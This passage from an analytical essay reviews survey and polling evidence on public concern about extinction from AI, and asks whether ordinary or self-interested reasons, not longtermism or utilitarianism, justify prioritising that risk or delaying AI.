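One objection is that the questionnaire is too easy to agree with. It includes statements such as "It is important to consider the long-term consequences of our actions and decisions", and the average score in the ranking study was about 6 out of 7. Few of the people who scored highly would accept Greaves and MacAskill's arithmetic. A real link can also be hard to detect when nearly everyone scores highly. But in the same 903 people, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) found that scores on the questionnaire correlated with concern about climate change (0.41 to 0.50) and nuclear war (0.23 to 0.25). Concern for future generations seems to have made people worry about several threats to humanity, but not about AI. The team published the AI results in October 2023, and the relationship could have changed since.

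The 2025 paper also measured how concern for future generations correlated with two parts of utilitarian thinking in a sample of 542 Americans. The correlation was 0.31 with impartial beneficence, the belief that we should help strangers as readily as those close to us, and 0.01 with willingness to harm some people for the greater good. Ordinary people who cared about distant generations were no more willing than others to make the kind of sacrifice Torres fears longtermists will make, in which the living are harmed for the sake of the unborn.

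Across the paper's studies, roughly 20% of participants expressed high concern for all future generations, however distant. This is more than one might expect for a view that critics associate with a small group. But the figure depends on how the researchers defined high concern. In the study of 542 people, they counted anyone whose concern for people in every period, up to a million years ahead, exceeded the average participant's concern for people living 1,000 years from now.

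These results bear more on longtermism than on utilitarianism, because a utilitarian who counts only the living could score low on the questionnaire and still be terrified of AI. The most direct test of the utilitarian part of the charge would compare people's scores on a measure of utilitarian thinking with their worry about extinction from AI. Schubert and his co-authors gave their participants such a measure, but their experiment was about extinction from any cause.

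Belief that the world will end soon, by contrast, is associated with worry about AI. DW, the German broadcaster, describes a study in which one in three Americans saw the end of the world as "personal and imminent". Those who expected it in their lifetime tended to rate global risks, including AI, as more severe. Religion alone may not explain this, since religiosity did not predict concern in the Clearer Thinking study. According to *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, the University of British Columbia's account of the same research, people who thought humans were bringing about the end of the world supported more extreme action against global threats, while those who thought God or other divine forces controlled it were less likely to support prevention.

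## Whether ordinary reasons make extinction risk a priority

Most people think human extinction would be bad, but they think the same of cancer, war and poverty. A critic can accept that the worry is widespread and still argue that only a utilitarian or longtermist would put extinction ahead of problems that are killing people now. This argument concerns both how the public ranks extinction and how it has reason to rank it.

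### How high the public ranks it

The critic can point to The Argument's June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, in which 27% thought AI likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain adds that 25% thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought extinction likely and included it. About one in 14 of the voters who thought extinction likely therefore put AI in their top two, compared with about one in 18 of the other voters. These fractions are rough because the percentages are rounded, but thinking extinction likely seems to have had little effect on whether voters treated AI as a leading issue.

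The limit of two issues is strict, since a voter who ranked AI third would not have counted as making it a priority. The poll also came before the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, so AI may rank higher now.

In Britain, Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events. When YouGov let Britons pick up to three causes from a list in 2023, about 17% picked AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people find extinction by AI plausible only when it is mentioned, or think of it but fear looking silly. These answers are about which dangers are likely, so someone who leaves AI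 out may still think that extinction by AI would be as bad as extinction by any other cause.

Coleman and colleagues asked more directly about priorities in five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants considered preventing extinction a priority for society and thought it deserved far more resources. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%, and said the chance would have to be about 30% before prevention became the highest priority. Arguments did little to change these judgements, whereas a one-line reminder had doubled the share of Schubert's participants who found extinction uniquely bad.

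A 5% chance that 8 billion people die means 400 million expected deaths, several times the combined toll of the two world wars. Someone who ranked problems by expected deaths would probably put extinction first long before the chance reached 30%, or 2.4 billion expected deaths. So the critic is right that most people rank extinction lower than a utilitarian would. But the CAIS statement's signatories asked only that extinction risk from AI be *a* global priority, and Coleman's participants took much the same view of extinction in general.

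### Distance, doubt and helplessness

People may rank extinction low for reasons unrelated to their moral views. They may doubt it will happen, feel it is remote from their lives, or think they can do nothing about it.

Doubt explains many of the British answers, but it can't explain why a quarter of American voters thought extinction likely and still ranked other issues higher. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Some voters may also have ticked "likely" without much thought.

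In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI would move people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling from sets of four. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. According to the abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the results section it ranks last or second to last in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

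The researchers work for organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation, and they take extinction seriously, so they had little reason to want this result. But their method only compares messages with one another, so respondents could have found all 18 moving and still put extinction last. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly written message could lower its average, as happened with mental health.

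Respondents gave weapons of mass destruction higher priority than existential risk, although both could kill huge numbers of people. This suggests that they had trouble with the scenario, not with the idea that mass death matters. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that nobody has experienced an AI takeover, whereas many viewers of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, remembered bombed cities. They credit the film with raising the salience of nuclear weapons, meaning how much the issue weighed with people unprompted. If they are right, a danger on this scale can become a public priority without longtermism.

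The evidence for helplessness is weaker. Trippenbach's team describes research in which people in five countries spoke of AI as something that happens to them. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that people's ideas about how the world will end affect whether they want to prevent global threats or ignore them. Neither finding shows how many people would rank extinction higher if they thought they could do something about it.

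Distance and helplessness could also explain the 30% threshold that Coleman's participants set, but doubt about the risk could not, because they were asked what they would think if the chance were higher. The threshold is therefore the best evidence that ordinary moral views differ from a utilitarian's.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 American and British participants. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read five about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI.

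The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second study, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The third study, with 4,800 participants, found no such drop.

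This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. But participants could rate every risk highly without giving anything up, whereas a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money. So the critics could still be right about how institutions divide their attention.

Participants also thought AI was less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses. But they rated the impact of each, if it occurred, about equally. People can't easily use a ten-point scale to show that they think one outcome is thousands of times worse than another, but the ratings don't indicate that they considered extinction uniquely bad.

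### "You and everyone you know"

People may have reason to rank extinction differently from how they rank it in polls. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that concern for the present generation is enough to make it a priority. He cites a forecast that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If that is roughly right, an AI whose goals conflict with ours might kill "you and everyone you know", and people can find that alarming without caring about the year 30,000. He thinks campaigners who talk about longtermism are making people accept a controversial philosophy before they hear about a danger to their own lives.

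Alexander also claims that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists would nearly always fund the same projects. Suppose a project lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a million. With 7 billion people alive, it would save 7,000 lives in expectation. Alexander estimates that saving 7,000 people through the most effective charities would cost about $30 million, or roughly $4,300 each. A donor who cares only about people alive today should therefore prefer the project if it costs less than $30 million.

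Alexander has to construct a special case to make the two outlooks disagree. In it, the choice is between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and removing a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people then alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so the short-termist is indifferent. The longtermist strongly prefers to prevent the war because of everyone who would otherwise never be born. Alexander doubts that such choices come up in practice, since nobody can end a billion people's poverty for certain.

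These sums leave out future people, but they still treat a tiny chance of saving everyone as equal to saving thousands of people for certain. A utilitarian would accept that, but many other people would not, because the project will almost certainly save nobody, whereas the charities will save 7,000 people whose lives are in danger now.

When the risk is large, people need no moral theory to worry about it. Shulman and Thornley estimate that an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The reason to want that risk reduced is the same kind of reason people have to wear a seat belt. The estimate relies partly on Toby Ord's 1-in-10 figure for AI, which Torres would reject, but that is a disagreement about the odds.

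### What a government would pay

Governments put a price on small reductions in risk. If people would pay $700 on average to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, 10,000 people would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Officials use such figures to decide whether a safer road is worth building. This method adds up lives too, but it is based on what people would pay for their own safety, not on a duty to maximise everyone's well-being.

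Shulman and Thornley apply the method to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's chance of dying would then fall by at least 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 lives in expectation across 330 million people. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Because governments value later benefits less, they discount this by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive, which is still more than the package would cost.

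The weakest step is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that resemble ours as far as we can tell, and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but nobody has measured either figure.

AI safety and governance would also account for very little of the cost, at most about $10 billion. Most of the money would go to defences against pandemics. On the same assumptions, the AI spending would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. This threshold is much easier to meet, but it justifies only modest spending.

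The smallest reduction in extinction risk worth paying for depends on who pays and whose lives they count. The table applies the figures from Alexander and from Shulman and Thornley to a $30 million project. It leaves out discounting, and its last row uses Bostrom's conservative estimate of future lives.

| Who decides | Lives counted | Most they would pay per life | Smallest cut in extinction risk worth $30 million |
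|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 330 million Americans | $7 million | About 1 in 77 million |
| Donor who counts the living | 7 billion | About $4,300 | 1 in 1 million |
| Donor who counts future people | 10¹⁶ | About $4,300 | About 1 in 1.4 trillion |

The government accepts a smaller reduction in risk than the donor who counts everyone alive, because it will pay far more to save one of its own citizens than a charity pays to save a stranger. If the $400 billion package prevents 5 million expected deaths worldwide, it costs $80,000 per life, about 19 times what Alexander's charities spend. An impartial utilitarian who ignored future people might well prefer the charities, at least until they ran out of people they could save at that price. Here again, partiality towards compatriots is a stronger reason to prevent extinction than this kind of utilitarianism.

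If the probability is between one in a million and one in a trillion, the donor's case depends entirely on future people. So does the case for very expensive measures. Shulman and Thornley's examples include paying researchers not to develop slightly risky technologies, and building self-sustaining colonies, perhaps far underground, whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for these measures, a government might have to cut pensions and medical care. It could justify the cuts only by holding that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, and Shulman and Thornley think voters would remove that government from office.

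But a person can value humanity's future without being a utilitarian. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a small humanity that lasts a long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner. They seem to value humanity's survival itself, not only the well-being of the people in it. That could justify some spending on distant generations, but the study does not show how much people would give up for humanity's survival.

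### When the living would gain from faster AI

In a reply to Alexander's post, William MacAskill agrees that global catastrophes would deserve far more attention even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years, but he thinks Alexander's approach could backfire. People who hear only that AI matters to them personally may also notice how much they could gain from it, including a much longer life. If they think the risk is small by comparison, they will want AI sooner. MacAskill compares this with telling people to eat less meat for their health, since they may replace beef with chicken, which does nothing for animals.

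Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, largely holds the view that MacAskill feared. Barnett wants faster AI because it could bring better medicine and greater wealth to billions of people alive today, and thinks nobody can predict its effects over millions of years. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point.

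Simple arithmetic supports both judgements. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is just under 0.8% of the 8 billion people alive. If advanced AI could prevent all those deaths, delaying it would be worthwhile only if each year of delay cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A one-year delay that cut the risk by ten points would easily meet that threshold, while a ten-year delay that cut it by one point would fall well short. The assumption that AI could prevent every death is very generous, and longer delays would be justified if it prevented fewer. Barnett also thinks that extinction is very unlikely and that waiting would hardly reduce the risk, because engineers make technologies safer mainly by using them and fixing what goes wrong.

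Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model that allows for waiting, people have a 2.5% chance of dying each year without superintelligence and a very small chance with it, while safety research steadily lowers the risk that the launch kills everyone. If research removes a tenth of that risk each year, life expectancy is highest when the launch comes as soon as the risk falls to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would cut the risk by about two points, but about 2% of people would die that year who would have lived if an earlier launch had gone well. If research halved the risk each year, life expectancy would be highest if the launch waited until the risk was about 3%.

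A longtermist would wait far longer to deploy AGI, because even hundreds of millions of deaths from delay would be tiny compared with the loss of all future generations. Purely selfish people might wait less. Binder (2021) warns in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger risks with AI than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Self-interest can therefore give people a reason to risk extinction, even though it also gives them a reason to fear it.

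Quinnipiac and CBS News polls both found that most Americans want AI development to slow down. Bostrom allows that people may say they want something other than what would maximise their own life expectancy. They may think AI is riskier or less beneficial than his models assume, care about their grandchildren or future generations, or misjudge their own interests. They may also dislike the gamble itself. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, although others might call that an even bet.

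Bostrom's reasoning implies that the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence soonest, because they have the least to lose by gambling. Polling by age partly fits this. In 2023, YouGov found that Americans over 65 were half as likely as those under 30 to be concerned about extinction from AI. Polling by income does not fit, because Trippenbach and colleagues report that poorer people were considerably more worried than average about AI's negative effects. They link this worry to a feeling that the system does not work in poorer people's favour. People who feel that way have little reason to expect a share of the extra 1,400 years of life.
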